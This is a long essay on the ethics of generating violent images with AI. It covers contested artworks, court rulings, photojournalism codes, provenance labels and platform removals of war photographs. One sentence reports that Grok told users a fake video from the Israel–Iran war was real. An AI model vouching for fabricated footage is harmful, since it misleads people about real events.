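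The tapestry had hung there for more than 17 years. Only the speaker and the occasion had changed, and Picasso could not have foreseen either. A developer deciding whether to make a picture also can't foresee all the ways it will be used, so inspecting the picture more closely can't prevent every awkward use.

### "Open Casket" and other people's suffering

In 1955 two white men in Mississippi lynched Emmett Till, a 14-year-old Black boy. His mother, Mamie Till, insisted on an open coffin at his funeral so that people would see what racism had done to him. *Jet* and *The Chicago Defender* published a photograph of his mutilated body. In August 2016 Dana Schutz, a white American painter, based *Open Casket* partly on that photograph. She was responding to news coverage of gun violence, particularly police shootings of Black men. The Whitney Museum in New York included the painting in its 2017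 Biennial, a large survey of contemporary art.

Critics mainly objected to a white artist using Black suffering, rather than accusing Schutz of approving of lynching. The artist Parker Bright stood in front of the painting in a T-shirt with "Black Death Spectacle" on the back. Hannah Black, a British artist, wrote an open letter asking the curators to remove the painting and urging that somebody destroy it. She argued that white artists had long turned Black suffering into profit and entertainment, and that Schutz was doing so again, whatever her intentions. In Black's view, Mamie Till had shown her son's body for a purpose that white people could not fully share. Black also argued that Schutz could not simply appeal to creative freedom, because white people's freedom had rested on restricting other people's.

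Schutz replied that she didn't know what it was like to be Black in America but did know what it was like to be a mother, and said the painting would never be for sale. This answers only part of the objection about profit, since a major exhibition builds a painter's reputation even if she sells nothing. The Cuban-American artist Coco Fusco called the demand for destruction censorship and pointed to a long history of anti-racist art by white people. Kara Walker, a Black American artist known for her pictures of slavery, said that painting is full of violent stories that don't belong to the painter's own life. The curators, Christopher Lew and Mia Locks, kept *Open Casket* on the wall.

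They were right to keep it. A rule that only members of a group may depict its suffering would exclude too much. It would exclude "Strange Fruit", the song about lynching that Billie Holiday made famous, because a white schoolteacher, Abel Meeropol, wrote it. A generator applying the rule would also need to ask users their race, and could not check the answer.

A narrower and more persuasive objection is that Schutz turned Emmett Till's face into thick smears of paint, when his mother, Mamie Till, wanted people to see exactly what the killers had done to it. Lisa Whittington, an African-American artist, had painted Till's face in 2012 as it was before and after the lynching. Her title, *How She Sent Him and How She Got Him Back*, refers to his mother. Whittington's picture is also violent, but it's harder to look at without thinking of a particular boy. Someone who depicts a real victim should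 have a reason to use that person, and should consider what the family wanted others to see.

### Does artistic value justify violent content?

People who defend violent art often rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Showing violence is different from approving of it.
2. Some violent pictures have artistic value, for example because they help viewers grasp what an event was like.
3. In some of those pictures, the value depends on the violence. Without its corpses, *The Trench* would mostly be a painting of mud.
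4. This value outweighs the distress and offence that the picture causes.

If all four are true of a picture, the artist was justified in making it violent. The third premise covers only the violence that the picture's value depends on, so the argument does not excuse unlimited gore. The fourth is the weakest. Black in effect denies it in the letter, because the people who bear the distress may not be the people who enjoy the art. It also fails for some pictures, such as death threats, even when they are beautifully drawn.

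The argument weighs artistic value and moral faults against each other as separate things. The philosopher Berys Gaut disagrees in *The Ethical Criticism of Art* (1998). He starts from the idea that works of art call for particular responses, such as amusement at a comedy or excitement at a thriller. A work is flawed if its audience has good reason not to respond that way, as when a thriller isn't thrilling. One good reason is that the response would be unethical, as delight in someone's agony would be. A work that calls for such delight is therefore flawed as art, though it may have enough other merits to be good overall.

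Gaut's argument concerns the attitude a work conveys, not its subject, so *Der Krieg* does better on his test than a cheerful, bloodless cartoon about torture. Wolfradt defended *The Trench* in much the same way in 1924, saying that disgust was the proper response to it.

The philosopher Daniel Jacobson objects that a cruel joke can be funny even if it is wrong to laugh at it. This is a serious problem for Gaut, because if the joke is funny, it has succeeded as a joke, and its cruelty is a moral fault rather than a comic one.

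Noël Carroll makes the more cautious claim in *Moderate Moralism* (1996) that a moral fault is sometimes an artistic fault, because it stops a morally sensitive audience from responding as the work requires. His example is Bret Easton Ellis's novel *American Psycho*, a satire about a banker who is a serial killer. Carroll thinks its murders are so gruesome that readers can't enjoy the satire. The 2000 film gives this some support, since it keeps much of the killing off screen and is easier to laugh at. But critics reply that the artistic fault is just the failure to engage the audience, whatever its cause.

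Neither philosopher's argument justifies banning flawed works, and a developer should not refuse a picture because it would be bad art. But a developer can draw on their arguments to consider what response a picture calls for, which is more useful than asking how much blood it shows.

### What the US Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court has rejected the idea that violent material must have artistic value to be legally protected. *United States v. Stevens* (2010) concerned a federal law against making, selling or possessing depictions of animal cruelty for commercial gain. The law exempted material with serious artistic, educational, journalistic or similar value. Robert Stevens had been sentenced to 37 months in prison for selling videos of dogfights.

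The Court struck down the law by eight votes to one because it was broad enough to cover ordinary hunting videos. The government had proposed that courts decide whether a category of speech deserves protection by weighing its value against its harm to society, an idea the Court called "startling and dangerous". It added that most everyday speech lacks the serious value the law's exception required, yet the Constitution still protects it. The justices left open whether a narrower law against "crush videos", in which people torture small animals to death, would be valid. Congress passed such a law later that year.

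In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down a California law against selling or renting certain violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that American obscenity law covers sexual material and not violence, and that the country has no tradition of keeping violent stories from children, citing the Brothers Grimm and the blinding of the Cyclops in Homer. California relied on studies linking violent games to aggression, but the majority found that these showed at most a correlation. Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the law was invalid, because he thought it too vague, but he warned against assuming that new interactive technology is just like older media.

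Both decisions apply the First Amendment, which limits governments, not private companies. OpenAI may refuse to generate a dogfight picture that Congress could not ban, and the user has no constitutional claim against it. Many other countries let their governments restrict more speech, including some pictures that glorify violence.

Still, the Court's objection to judging speech by its value applies to companies too. A developer that required "serious artistic value" would have to judge the artistic merit of millions of requests, and would probably refuse most horror. A developer has more reason than a government to be cautious, because its own system makes the picture and refusing a request doesn't send anyone to prison. But it should base that caution on likely harm and let users judge artistic merit.

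### Whether the user is an artist

A user who types one sentence into a generator resembles Dix's dealer, Karl Nierendorf, more than Dix. According to MoMA, Nierendorf encouraged Dix to make prints for wide distribution, but he isn't considered the artist. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office similarly concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control to be considered authors. A user who rejects thirty versions, repaints the hands and chooses a title does much more of an artist's work.

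But a developer doesn't need to settle this. The teacher in request B, who wants a drawing of a massacre for a history lesson, has a good reason without being an artist, and anyone can claim to be an artist. Effort is an equally poor test, since Ernst Friedrich only added captions to other people's photographs, while a harasser may spend hours perfecting a threat. Intention is more relevant because it affects what the user will do with the picture, though the generator receives only what the user types.

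Scale makes a bigger difference. Nierendorf sold one complete portfolio of *Der Krieg* from an edition of seventy, according to MoMA. At 3 billion pictures a week, an error that occurs once in a million pictures occurs 3,000 times. This is a good reason for strict rules where a single picture can do serious harm, as with threats against real people. Scale also makes the objection to *Open Casket* more pressing, since thousands of users could make pictures of a murdered child without thinking about the child or the family.

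When the victims are invented, the scale of image generators is a reason to be more lenient. An artist whom one gallery rejects can try another. After Cologne gave up *The Trench*, exhibitions in Zurich, Berlin and Munich showed it within eighteen months. But a few large developers decide what a great many users can generate, so an overcautious rule at one of them blocks far more pictures than any museum director could.

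Complaints about such rules are common, though these examples don't involve violence. Researchers at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, argued in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *AI chatbots refuse to produce ‘controversial’ output* (2024) that generative AI has important shortcomings on free expression. The legal scholar Katrina Geddes, whose forthcoming 2026 article Jotwell reviews, asked ChatGPT for a picture of Captain America as a queer Black man from Brooklyn, and it refused. In *The Death of Artistic Expression*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one frustrated user complains that the image checks blocked "cosmic art with emotion", though this is only a single person's account. These cases suggest that developers sometimes refuse harmless pictures, but they don't help much in deciding how much gore to allow.

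### Request D: the horror poster

Request D is for a film poster that shows the mutilated body of a fictional victim. Nothing in it suggests approval of the killing. Horror films use murder to frighten people, and fear and disgust are reasonable responses to a murder. The victim is invented, so the poster doesn't exploit a real person's suffering or hurt a victim's family.

Gratuitous gore is harder to identify, because nobody knows exactly how much gore a poster needs to be frightening. The developer can use the request as a guide. A request for a "mutilated" body calls for visible wounds, so covering the body with a clean sheet would amount to refusing without saying so. It doesn't call for exposed organs, and the generator shouldn't add them. The designer should decide whether a severed hand in a doorway would be scarier than the whole corpse.

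A poster, unlike a film, reaches people who haven't chosen to look at it. In 2007 the distributor of the horror film *Captivity* put up billboards showing a young woman's abduction, torture and death after the American film industry's ratings body rejected them. The ratings body suspended its review of the film as a penalty. The dispute was about showing the pictures in public streets, which is a matter for distributors, advertisers and platforms. A generator can offer a milder version for public display, but it doesn't need to withhold the original.

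Some changes to the poster would matter more than extra blood. If the user wanted the corpse in a seductive pose, the picture would present the killing as arousing, and the generator should at least change the pose. If the victim had a real person's face, the request would raise the same problems as request F, the edit that shows a named person beaten. A photorealistic body could also pass for a crime-scene photograph if someone cropped out the film's title. An illustrated style avoids this and is a sensible default, although an invented body in no identifiable place has limited use for deception. For an adult user, the generator should make the poster, with an invented face and visible wounds.

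## Documentation: what photojournalism codes require, and whether generated pictures can meet it

Goya captioned one of his war prints, which shows villagers fleeing, "I saw it". The caption presents the print as testimony, so anyone who relies on it has to trust Goya. A photograph of the same scene would need less trust, because a camera also records people the photographer never noticed. This is why news organisations treat photographs as records, and it is the main reason to doubt that a generated picture can document an event.

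### How a photograph depends on what it shows

The philosopher Kendall Walton gave the best-known account of this difference in *Transparent Pictures* (1984). He argued that photographs are transparent, meaning that when we look at a photograph of a dead relative, we literally see the relative. *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* sets out two conditions behind this claim. The picture must depend on the scene, so that it would have looked different if your great-grandmother had smiled instead of frowning. This dependence must also not pass through anyone's beliefs or intentions.

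A careful drawing also depends on the scene, but only through what the artist believes is there. Walton imagines an explorer who comes out of the jungle with pictures of a dinosaur. If the explorer was hallucinating, sketches would still show a dinosaur, but photographs wouldn't.

Most philosophers who have written about Walton's claim doubt that we literally see through photographs, although *Seeing Through Photographs* (2021) defends it. In *Looking Again through Photographs*, Walton recounts Edwin Martin's objection that footprints and seismograph traces are produced just as mechanically, yet nobody sees an earthquake through a seismogram. Martin's objection applies only to the word "see". A seismogram is still an excellent record of an earthquake, and for documentation all that matters is that the record depends on the event.

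The philosopher Catharine Abell contrasts two ways of drawing a mountain. An artist might copy the mountain's actual outline, so that a different mountain would have produced a different drawing. Or the artist might use a stock formula for drawing mountains, and then the drawing need not depend on that mountain at all. An image generator given a mountain's name works more like the artist using the formula, though its formula comes from a very large number of pictures, some of which may show the real mountain.

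### Can a generated picture be a record?

The case against generated pictures as records goes like this:

1. A picture is a record of an event only if its content depends on how that event went.
2. The dependence must not run through somebody's beliefs.
3. The content of a generated picture depends on the training pictures, the random starting noise and the words of the request, and not on the event.
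4. So a generated picture can't be a record of an event.

Staged photographs show that a picture's dependence on what was in front of the lens is not enough, because the caption must also be accurate. In July 1863 Alexander Gardner's team photographed a dead Confederate soldier behind a stone wall at Gettysburg, and Gardner published the picture as the home of a rebel sharpshooter. The historian William Frassanito later worked out that the photographers had first photographed the body about forty yards away, then carried it to the wall and added a rifle. The picture is a true record of a dead man and a wall, but no sharpshooter made a last stand there.

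Parts of a composite can each depend on what was in front of the camera even when the whole picture does not. In 2003 the Los Angeles Times fired the photographer Brian Walski for merging two of his photographs of a British soldier and Iraqi civilians near Basra. The merged picture showed people who had been there, but in a moment that never happened. Phones can now create the same problem as they take a picture. In 2023 a Reddit user photographed a deliberately blurred picture of the Moon with a Samsung phone, and the phone's software used what it had learned about the Moon to add craters that the blur had removed.

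Drawings from testimony show that the requirement that no beliefs intervene is too strict. David Olère, a painter whom the SS forced to work in a crematorium at Birkenau, drew the building and the killings from memory after the war. At the London libel trial in 2000 between the Holocaust denier David Irving and the historian Deborah Lipstadt, the architectural historian Robert Jan van Pelt used these drawings as evidence, partly because Olère's plan of the crematorium matched the SS architects' own. The drawings depend on Olère's beliefs, but it would be odd to deny that they are records. They are as reliable as the witness, and other evidence can support or undermine them. Yetter-Chappell (2018) goes further and argues that we literally see through some paintings.

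A defender of generated pictures could argue that their content can depend on real events. Suppose a survivor describes a scene with two guards, and someone types the description into a generator. If the survivor had remembered three guards, the picture would have shown three. The number of guards in the picture therefore depends on the event, through the survivor's memory and words, much as it would in a police sketch.

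A police sketch can leave out whatever the witness didn't notice, but a photorealistic picture can't leave a guard's face blank, so the generator invents one, along with the paint on the walls and the weather. Generating the picture twice from the same description would separate some of the invention from the testimony, because whatever changes between the two versions didn't come from the witness. Details that stay the same might have come from the witness, or they might just be common in pictures of guards.

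American courts already treat reconstructions roughly this way. In *Commonwealth v. Serge* (2006), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld a murder conviction after prosecutors showed the jury a computer animation of the shooting. The trial judge had told jurors that the animation only illustrated the experts' opinions, and its makers had left out blood, facial expressions and sound. Under a federal rule of evidence in force since December 2024, such an illustrative aid isn't evidence, and jurors normally can't take it into their deliberations. In 2024 a Washington State judge was stricter, excluding a phone video of a shooting that the defence had sharpened using AI, because the software had added detail by opaque methods and the defence was offering the result as evidence of what happened.

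A picture generated from a survivor's testimony can illustrate it, but the testimony remains the record. Someone who doubts the survivor should go back to what the survivor said, because the picture can't resolve anything the testimony leaves uncertain.

### What the photojournalism codes require

The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), an American organization, has a code of ethics for visual journalists. Most of its clauses cover how to behave around real people and events, and some make little sense for a picture that involves neither.

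| What the NPPA asks of photographers | What this means for a generated picture |
|---|---|
| Represent subjects accurately and comprehensively | Fails for every detail the generator invents |
| Resist staged photo opportunities, and don't try to influence events | Hard to apply, since there is no event and the user directs the whole scene |
| Provide context and avoid stereotypes | Possible, though a vague request leaves the training pictures to fill in the stereotype |
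| Treat subjects with dignity, and victims with compassion | Possible |
| Intrude on private grief only for an "overriding and justifiable need to see" | No photographer intrudes, but a picture of a real family's loss still can |
| Keep the content and context of a picture intact when editing | Applies when a user uploads a real photograph |
| Don't manipulate pictures in ways that mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects | Possible if viewers know how the picture was made |

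The clause on grief contains the main justification for publishing photographs of terrible events. Editors who printed the 1972 photograph of a naked girl fleeing napalm in Vietnam could say that the public needed to see what the war was doing. This defence doesn't apply to a generated picture, because such a picture wouldn't let anyone see what happened. It needs some other justification, such as helping people understand an event they already have good reason to believe took place.

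The NPPA's code bans misleading manipulation, but whether that covers generated pictures is disputable. According to a commentary on the University of Georgia's visual journalism site, the code is broad enough to forbid making or using them. Read literally, though, the clause forbids misleading people, which a clearly labelled illustration needn't do. The NPPA settled the question for its own competition, *Best of Photojournalism 2024*, by barring the use of generative tools to create, expand or alter pictures in any way.

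RTDNA's *Graphic Content*, a checklist from an American association of broadcast journalists, helps editors decide whether to use a real graphic picture. It suggests that newsrooms ask what journalistic purpose the material serves, whether it is the only way to tell the story, and how they would defend the decision to a victim's family. It also asks whether it is necessary to show blood on the pavement, whether covering the body would be enough, and whether the footage could make a neighbourhood seem more dangerous than it is. The association adds that its duty of respect applies equally to the living and the dead.

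Krueger's *Language of the Image* presents a checklist from the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, with separate questions for taking a picture and for publishing it. The first set covers privacy, distance and compassion at the scene. Before publishing, editors should ask about the news value, the motive and the likely consequences, and how they would feel if they were in the photograph. Developers can use the publishing questions almost unchanged. The one about alternatives is especially useful because a generator can make a milder picture.

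News agencies have stricter rules, some of which predate generative AI. Nieman Reports reprints a 1990 memo in which Vincent Alabiso, the Associated Press's executive photo editor, told staff that the agency does not alter photographs. Amanda Barrett's *Standards around generative AI* (2023) extended this rule to AI, barring AP staff from using it to add or remove anything in a photograph. The agency also won't distribute generated pictures that it suspects are false depictions of reality, unless the generated illustration is itself the subject of a story and is clearly labeled in the caption. The AP revised its AI guidelines in 2026, and the changes listed in MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) are about work with text, such as translation and headlines.

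The German agency dpa (2026) generally bans generated photographs and video from its news services, with a similar exception for fakes that become news. Most newsrooms that have rules on AI also ban making images with it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How to develop AI guidelines* (2026).

World Press Photo runs a leading photojournalism contest. Its rules for 2026, *What counts as manipulation*, require a camera and disqualify any entry with generated content. They allow limited noise reduction but not enlarging tools such as Adobe Super Resolution, which add information that the camera never captured. They also bar staging meant to mislead, but allow a re-enactment if it serves the story and the photographer discloses it. In 2023 the organisers planned to admit generated pictures to one experimental category, but dropped the idea within days after complaints, according to their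 statement *Rules change prohibits generative AI images in all categories*.

These rules cover only what may appear as news photography, so they don't imply that nobody should make such pictures. Under the Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics*, journalists should clearly label illustrations and re-enactments, which assumes that they will sometimes use them. According to Noveck's *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026), the society is now redrafting its code for the first time in 12 years, mainly because of AI.

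### Accuracy and dignity are separate duties

Under the World Press Photo rules, removing physical marks from a person's body counts as manipulation, so a photographer can't erase the wound on a dead man's face, even to preserve his dignity. The photographer can instead choose another frame, crop out unimportant details at the edge, or not enter the picture.

In August 1944, prisoners at Auschwitz secretly took four photographs. Two show bodies burning in the open air. One, tilted and blurred, shows naked women on their way to the gas chamber, and one shows little more than trees. Publishers later cropped the pictures and retouched the women to make them clearer. The originals are better records because the tilt and blur came from the photographer working in secret and in danger of death.

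In 2025 the Auschwitz Memorial objected to Facebook pages that posted generated portraits of Holocaust victims. Some pages had copied the Memorial's own posts about real people and replaced the photographs. Others invented both the people and their portraits. A BBC investigation that August found generated scenes of a violinist playing in the camp and lovers meeting at its fence, and traced many of the posts to people who made money from Facebook traffic. Many of these pictures were gentle, even flattering, and contained no violence, but the Memorial said they disrespected the victims.

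The Memorial was right, and its complaint is mostly about accuracy. When a photograph of a murdered woman survives, a generated portrait replaces her face with someone else's. Once readers learn that some of the touching stories are about invented victims, they have a reason to doubt the true ones, and Holocaust deniers will readily give them more reasons. A developer that screens only for gore would have allowed nearly all of these pictures.

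A picture can also fail in both ways at once. In January 2026 the White House published a photograph of a woman's arrest, altered to make her appear to be sobbing. The Secretary of Homeland Security had posted a version half an hour earlier in which she looked composed, according to PetaPixel's *NPPA ‘Emphatically Opposes’ White House’s Manipulation of Journalistic Images* (2026). The NPPA condemned the alteration because it misled the public and damaged the historical record. The woman also had a complaint of her own, that the government had humiliated her with fake tears.

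### Three uses of generated pictures for real events

In 2023, to mark two years since mass protests in Colombia, Amnesty International posted generated pictures, including one of police dragging away a woman draped in the national flag. Amnesty labelled the pictures as AI-generated and said it wanted to protect protesters from retaliation by the state. But the stripes of the flag were in the wrong order and the police uniforms looked out of date. The Colombian photojournalist Juancho Torres asked in the Guardian what credibility an organisation has once it publishes such images. Amnesty took the pictures down, saying it didn't want the criticism to distract from the victims.

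Although Amnesty hadn't lied, there were two objections to its generated pictures. They were unnecessary, because photographers had covered those protests at considerable risk and Amnesty could have blurred the faces in a real photograph. A human rights organisation also depends on people believing its evidence, and police accused of beating protesters could dismiss the accusation more easily if the accuser were known for made-up pictures.

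*Exhibit A-i*, from the same year, answers the first complaint better. The Australian law firm Maurice Blackburn published photorealistic pictures made from the testimony of people Australia had detained on Nauru and Manus Island. The authorities had severely restricted journalists' access, so many of the incidents had never been photographed. The witnesses were also identifiable, and readers could compare each scene with a statement.

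Their photographic look is still hard to defend. It adds nothing to the testimony except the false impression that a camera was there. A drawing could have shown the same room, guards and injuries, and Olère's drawings have moved people for decades. The makers presumably chose realism because people react more strongly to photographs, but people react that way because they take photographs for records.

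The third case was ordinary deception. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a picture circulated that supposedly showed an Israeli F-35 fighter shot down in the Iranian desert. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, noticed that the bystanders were about as large as the vehicles and that the sand showed no sign of an impact. The team found that the three most popular fake videos of the war had more than 100 million views combined. Some users asked Grok whether a clip was real, and Grok answered that it was.

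Fact-checkers were lucky that the F-35 image contained mistakes that gave it away, and such mistakes are getting rarer. OpenAI acknowledges that the greater realism of ChatGPT Images 2.5 could, without safeguards, allow more convincing fakes of real people, places and events. A rule that relies on viewers noticing an odd shadow or a giant bystander will stop working as these mistakes disappear.

### What labels and provenance data can repair

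Provenance means where a picture came from and what has happened to it since. Developers mainly record it in two ways. C2PA is an industry standard for attaching a signed note to the file. The note can state what camera or program made the picture and describe any edits. The signature reveals tampering with the note, but it doesn't stop anyone from removing it, and people do so by accident when they take a screenshot. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, changes the pixels to add an invisible pattern that software can detect. The pattern usually survives cropping and compression, so it covers some cases where the C2PA note is lost. OpenAI uses both, and concedes that there is no single solution to provenance.

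Both methods work best on pictures made with models whose developers take part. Someone who runs a downloaded model can switch them off, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a picture is real. A valid camera signature doesn't show that the scene was genuine either, since a camera would also have signed Gardner's staged picture of the sharpshooter. In 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a user got one of its cameras to sign a picture it hadn't taken.

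Real photographs can also be mislabelled as AI-generated. In November 2026 the New York Times told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027, because some of its AI features aren't obvious to users and can leave metadata that identifies a real photograph as AI-generated, according to Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026). A routine colour correction could therefore discredit a war photographer's real picture. Brinsa reports in *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* (2026) that the ban applies only to the newspaper's own assignments and is meant to be temporary. But the problem will come back whenever an editing program hides generative features behind an ordinary button.

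A visible label is simpler and probably does more good, because people don't need software to read it. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Statement of Principles*, which a group of photojournalists and organisations agreed in response to AI, calls on publishers to explain any departure from its rules in a caption, a credit or an icon. This corrects a false belief about how the picture was made, but it can't fix the order of the flag's stripes or restore a victim's real face. People can also remove a label. Anyone could have cropped the notice off the Amnesty pictures.

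A label is enough when the picture would be acceptable to everyone who reads the label, and when removing the label would do little harm. A drawing easily meets these conditions, because viewers can see from its style that it isn't a photograph, even without the label. A photorealistic picture of a current massacre meets them poorly, because the people most likely to remove the label are those who want to deceive.

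### Request A: bodies in a city at war

Real photographs of the kind request A would imitate exist. In April 2022 journalists photographed dead civilians lying along a street in Bucha, outside Kyiv, after Russian troops withdrew. Russia's defence ministry said the scene was staged. The New York Times then used satellite images to show that the bodies had been lying in the same places for weeks, while Russian troops still held the town.

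That reply worked because the photographs showed bodies where they actually lay, and a satellite with no connection to the photographers had recorded them in the same positions. A generated picture of Bucha would have had no such record to match. If it had circulated alongside the real photographs, the ministry could have truthfully exposed it as fake and encouraged people to assume that the rest were fake too. Fulfilling request A could therefore harm the side it seems to support.

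Refusing to generate pictures that could pass as news photographs can still make deception harder, even though propagandists already pass off old photographs and video game footage as news. A recycled photograph has usually appeared somewhere before, so a fact-checker can find the earlier copy with a reverse image search, but a newly generated picture has no earlier copy to find. It can also match the city, the season and today's rumour, which an old photograph seldom does.

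The developer could cover the bodies with sheets, which would make the picture less graphic but just as deceptive. Removing the city's name would help a little by preventing the generator from adding recognisable landmarks, but a user could still put the name in a caption, and a damaged street of grey apartment blocks could belong to many wars. Changing the style would help most, because a charcoal drawing of the same street could still express grief or accuse an army, but few people would take it for proof.

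The user's stated purpose would make little difference, because the picture could be passed off as real just as easily. A film-maker who wants a reference picture can use an invented city and a drawn storyboard, though this is less convenient. The generator should decline to make the photorealistic version and offer the drawing instead.

### Request B: a massacre nobody photographed

No photograph exists of the massacre in request B, so the teacher's drawing doesn't take the place of one, and the label "illustration" would be true and sufficient. The teacher still has to decide what to base the drawing on.

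In the Sand Creek massacre of 29 November 1864, American soldiers attacked a camp of Cheyenne and Arapaho people in Colorado. Their commander, Colonel John Chivington, reported a victory over warriors. Captain Silas Soule, who had refused to let his company take part, wrote a letter describing soldiers killing women and children. If a teacher pasted Chivington's report into an image generator, pupils would see a battle, whereas Soule's letter would produce a picture of a massacre. If the prompt were only "Sand Creek", the picture would reflect whatever the model had learned from old paintings and western films.

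In request B, the generator can therefore improve accuracy by asking which account the teacher is using, keeping to what that account describes, and listing the details it had to invent. As an exercise, pupils could use the list to check the drawing against the letter and argue about what is missing. RTDNA asks whether graphic material is the only way to tell the story. Here it is not. Pupils do not need to see opened bodies to learn that soldiers killed unarmed families, so the drawing should show the killing and leave out most of the injuries.

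Pupils could also mistake a generated drawing for a historical record if it imitates an engraving of the 1860s, with yellowed paper and an illegible signature. A teacher should be able to ask for a period style, but the generator shouldn't add false signs of age or authorship, and the drawing should show the date it was made.

Howling Wolf, a Cheyenne who was at Sand Creek as a teenager, drew the fighting about ten years later, so his drawing is a record of it. The small picture shows men on horseback facing a line of gunfire, and it is less dramatic than anything a generator would produce. A good lesson would put it next to the generated drawing and ask the class which one they could use to learn something about the event that wasn't in the prompt.

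## War photographs that platforms removed and then restored

Newspaper editors no longer decide alone whether readers see a violent photograph, because many readers get their news through social networks whose policies may forbid it. Since 2016, these companies have removed several important war photographs and then restored them, usually after a public complaint. Developers of image generators can learn from these mistakes, but only where hosting a picture and making one raise the same problem.

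### The napalm photograph

On 8 June 1972, South Vietnamese forces dropped napalm on the village of Trang Bang after mistaking its inhabitants for enemy fighters. An Associated Press photograph shows five children running from the attack. Nine-year-old Phan Thi Kim Phuc is in the middle, naked and badly burned.

In August 2016 the Norwegian author Tom Egeland included this picture in a Facebook post about photographs that changed the history of warfare. Facebook removed it and barred him from posting for 24 hours, according to KQED's *After Facebook Censored Iconic Photo, Norwegian Newspaper Pushed Back*. Phuc, then 53, said through a spokeswoman that she was saddened by people who focused on the nudity rather than the picture's message. Egeland then shared her criticism, and Facebook removed that post too and suspended his account, according to Fortune's *Facebook Agrees to Reinstate Vietnam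 Photo After Censorship Backlash* (2016).

Other Norwegians posted the photograph in protest, and Facebook deleted it each time. Norway's largest newspaper, Aftenposten, also had it on its Facebook page. According to Index on Censorship's *Facebook undermines media freedom by removing Vietnam War photo* (2016), Facebook emailed to demand that the newspaper remove the photograph, then deleted it less than 24 hours later, before the editor-in-chief, Espen Egil Hansen, had replied.

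On 9 September Hansen printed the photograph on the front page with an open letter to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He complained that Facebook's rules did not distinguish a famous war photograph from child pornography, that the company applied them without room for judgement, and that it had punished Egeland for objecting. Hansen thought editors should weigh each picture separately. Cremer reports in *Norway uproar gets Facebook to stop censoring iconic photo* that Hansen also called it a pretence that anyone could write common global rules on what may be published.

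Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, posted the photograph the same day, and Facebook deleted it within hours. She then reposted it with other historic photographs, each with a black box over it, and accused the company of editing "our common history".

Facebook at first defended removing the photograph, saying it broke its rules on child nudity, Euronews reported. It also said it was looking for "the right balance" between free expression and a safe experience for its users (AlterNet, 2016). Later that Friday it reversed its decision. A spokesman said that because the picture was "an iconic image of historical importance", the value of letting people share it outweighed the value of protecting the community by removing it. According to DW's *Facebook reverses 'napalm girl' decision* (2016), the company still presumed that any picture of a naked child broke its rules. Facebook didn't apologise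 that day, but its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, soon wrote to Solberg that "we don't always get it right" (Zillman, 2016, *Sheryl Sandberg Apologizes for Facebook’s Removal of ‘Napalm Girl’ Photo*).

Facebook objected to the photograph's nudity and never claimed that the burns or the terror broke a rule. The Associated Press had also hesitated over the nudity in 1972, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020). The case is therefore poor evidence that rules on gore are too strict. It is better evidence that a rule against one danger, here the sexual exploitation of children, will catch very different pictures if the people or programs applying it look only for a visible feature such as a naked child.

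There is now a dispute about who took the photograph. The Associated Press credited its staff photographer Nick Ut, but a 2025 documentary, *The Stringer*, attributed it to a freelancer, Nguyen Thanh Nghe. World Press Photo, which had made it photo of the year in 1973, investigated and suspended Ut's credit in May 2025, according to PetaPixel's *World Press Photo Suspends Nick Ut’s Credit on ‘Napalm Girl’* (2025). Dorfman's *Disasters of War* (2026) reports that the organization thought Nghe had probably taken the picture, or possibly another Vietnamese photographer, Huynh Cong Phuc, but credited neither. The Associated Press investigated twice and found no definitive evidence for changing the credit, according to iNFOnews' *Photo group says it has ‘suspended attribution’ of historic Vietnam picture*. The agency told Hyperallergic that nobody can now prove exactly what happened, and Dorfman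 reports that it still uses Ut's byline. The dispute doesn't affect the picture's value as a record, because neither side doubts that napalm burned the girl on that road.

### Holocaust photographs and a Soviet flag

Facebook made nearly the same mistake in 2018. That August the Anne Frank Center, an American organisation, shared an article on the need for Holocaust education, with a photograph of starving children in Auschwitz. Facebook deleted the post under its nudity policy (Spiro, 2018). The Center complained on Twitter that the company allowed pages denying the Holocaust. Facebook restored the post and apologised, calling the photograph an "important image of historical significance", according to Business Insider.

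Facebook's automated checks flagged the Auschwitz museum's posts about victims for nudity and bullying, and the company deleted one by mistake before restoring it, according to Đuđić Kalinin in *Facebook's AI flags Auschwitz memorial photos for "nudity" and "bullying"*.

In May 2020, on the 75th anniversary of Germany's defeat, Facebook removed a coloured version of Yevgeny Khaldei's 1945 photograph of Soviet soldiers raising their flag over the Reichstag, the German parliament building in Berlin. The picture contained no nudity or violence. Olga Shirnina, a Moscow translator who colours historical photographs as a hobby, had posted it. Facebook suspended her for three days under its rule on dangerous individuals and organisations, which covers terrorists, organised hate and mass murder. Her pictures of Lenin and Stalin had caused no trouble. Facebook rejected her appeal and asked for a scan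 of her driving licence before letting her back, according to RFE/RL's *Facebook Suspends Russian Colorist For 'Dangerous' WWII Images*.

It is less clear what Facebook restored in this case. RT's *Freak V-Day glitch?* reports that the company blamed its algorithm, restored the deleted posts and apologised, but RT is Russian state media and was relying on a statement to Sputnik, another state outlet. RT also found that the black-and-white original passed Facebook's checks when the coloured version did not. If so, the software was probably reacting to the bright red flag and did not recognise the image as one of the best-known photographs of the war.

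### What YouTube removed from Syria

The largest losses were on YouTube. Syrians had used it since 2011 to publish phone videos of protests, and later of air strikes, chemical attacks and executions, in places that few foreign journalists could reach. In summer 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist and graphic videos. Within a few months it had shut about 180 channels connected with Syria, according to Hadi al-Khatib, co-founder of the Syrian Archive, a preservation group. The New Arab reported that the group had recovered about 20 channels, with 400,000 videos, and was waiting for a decision on another 150,000 videos.

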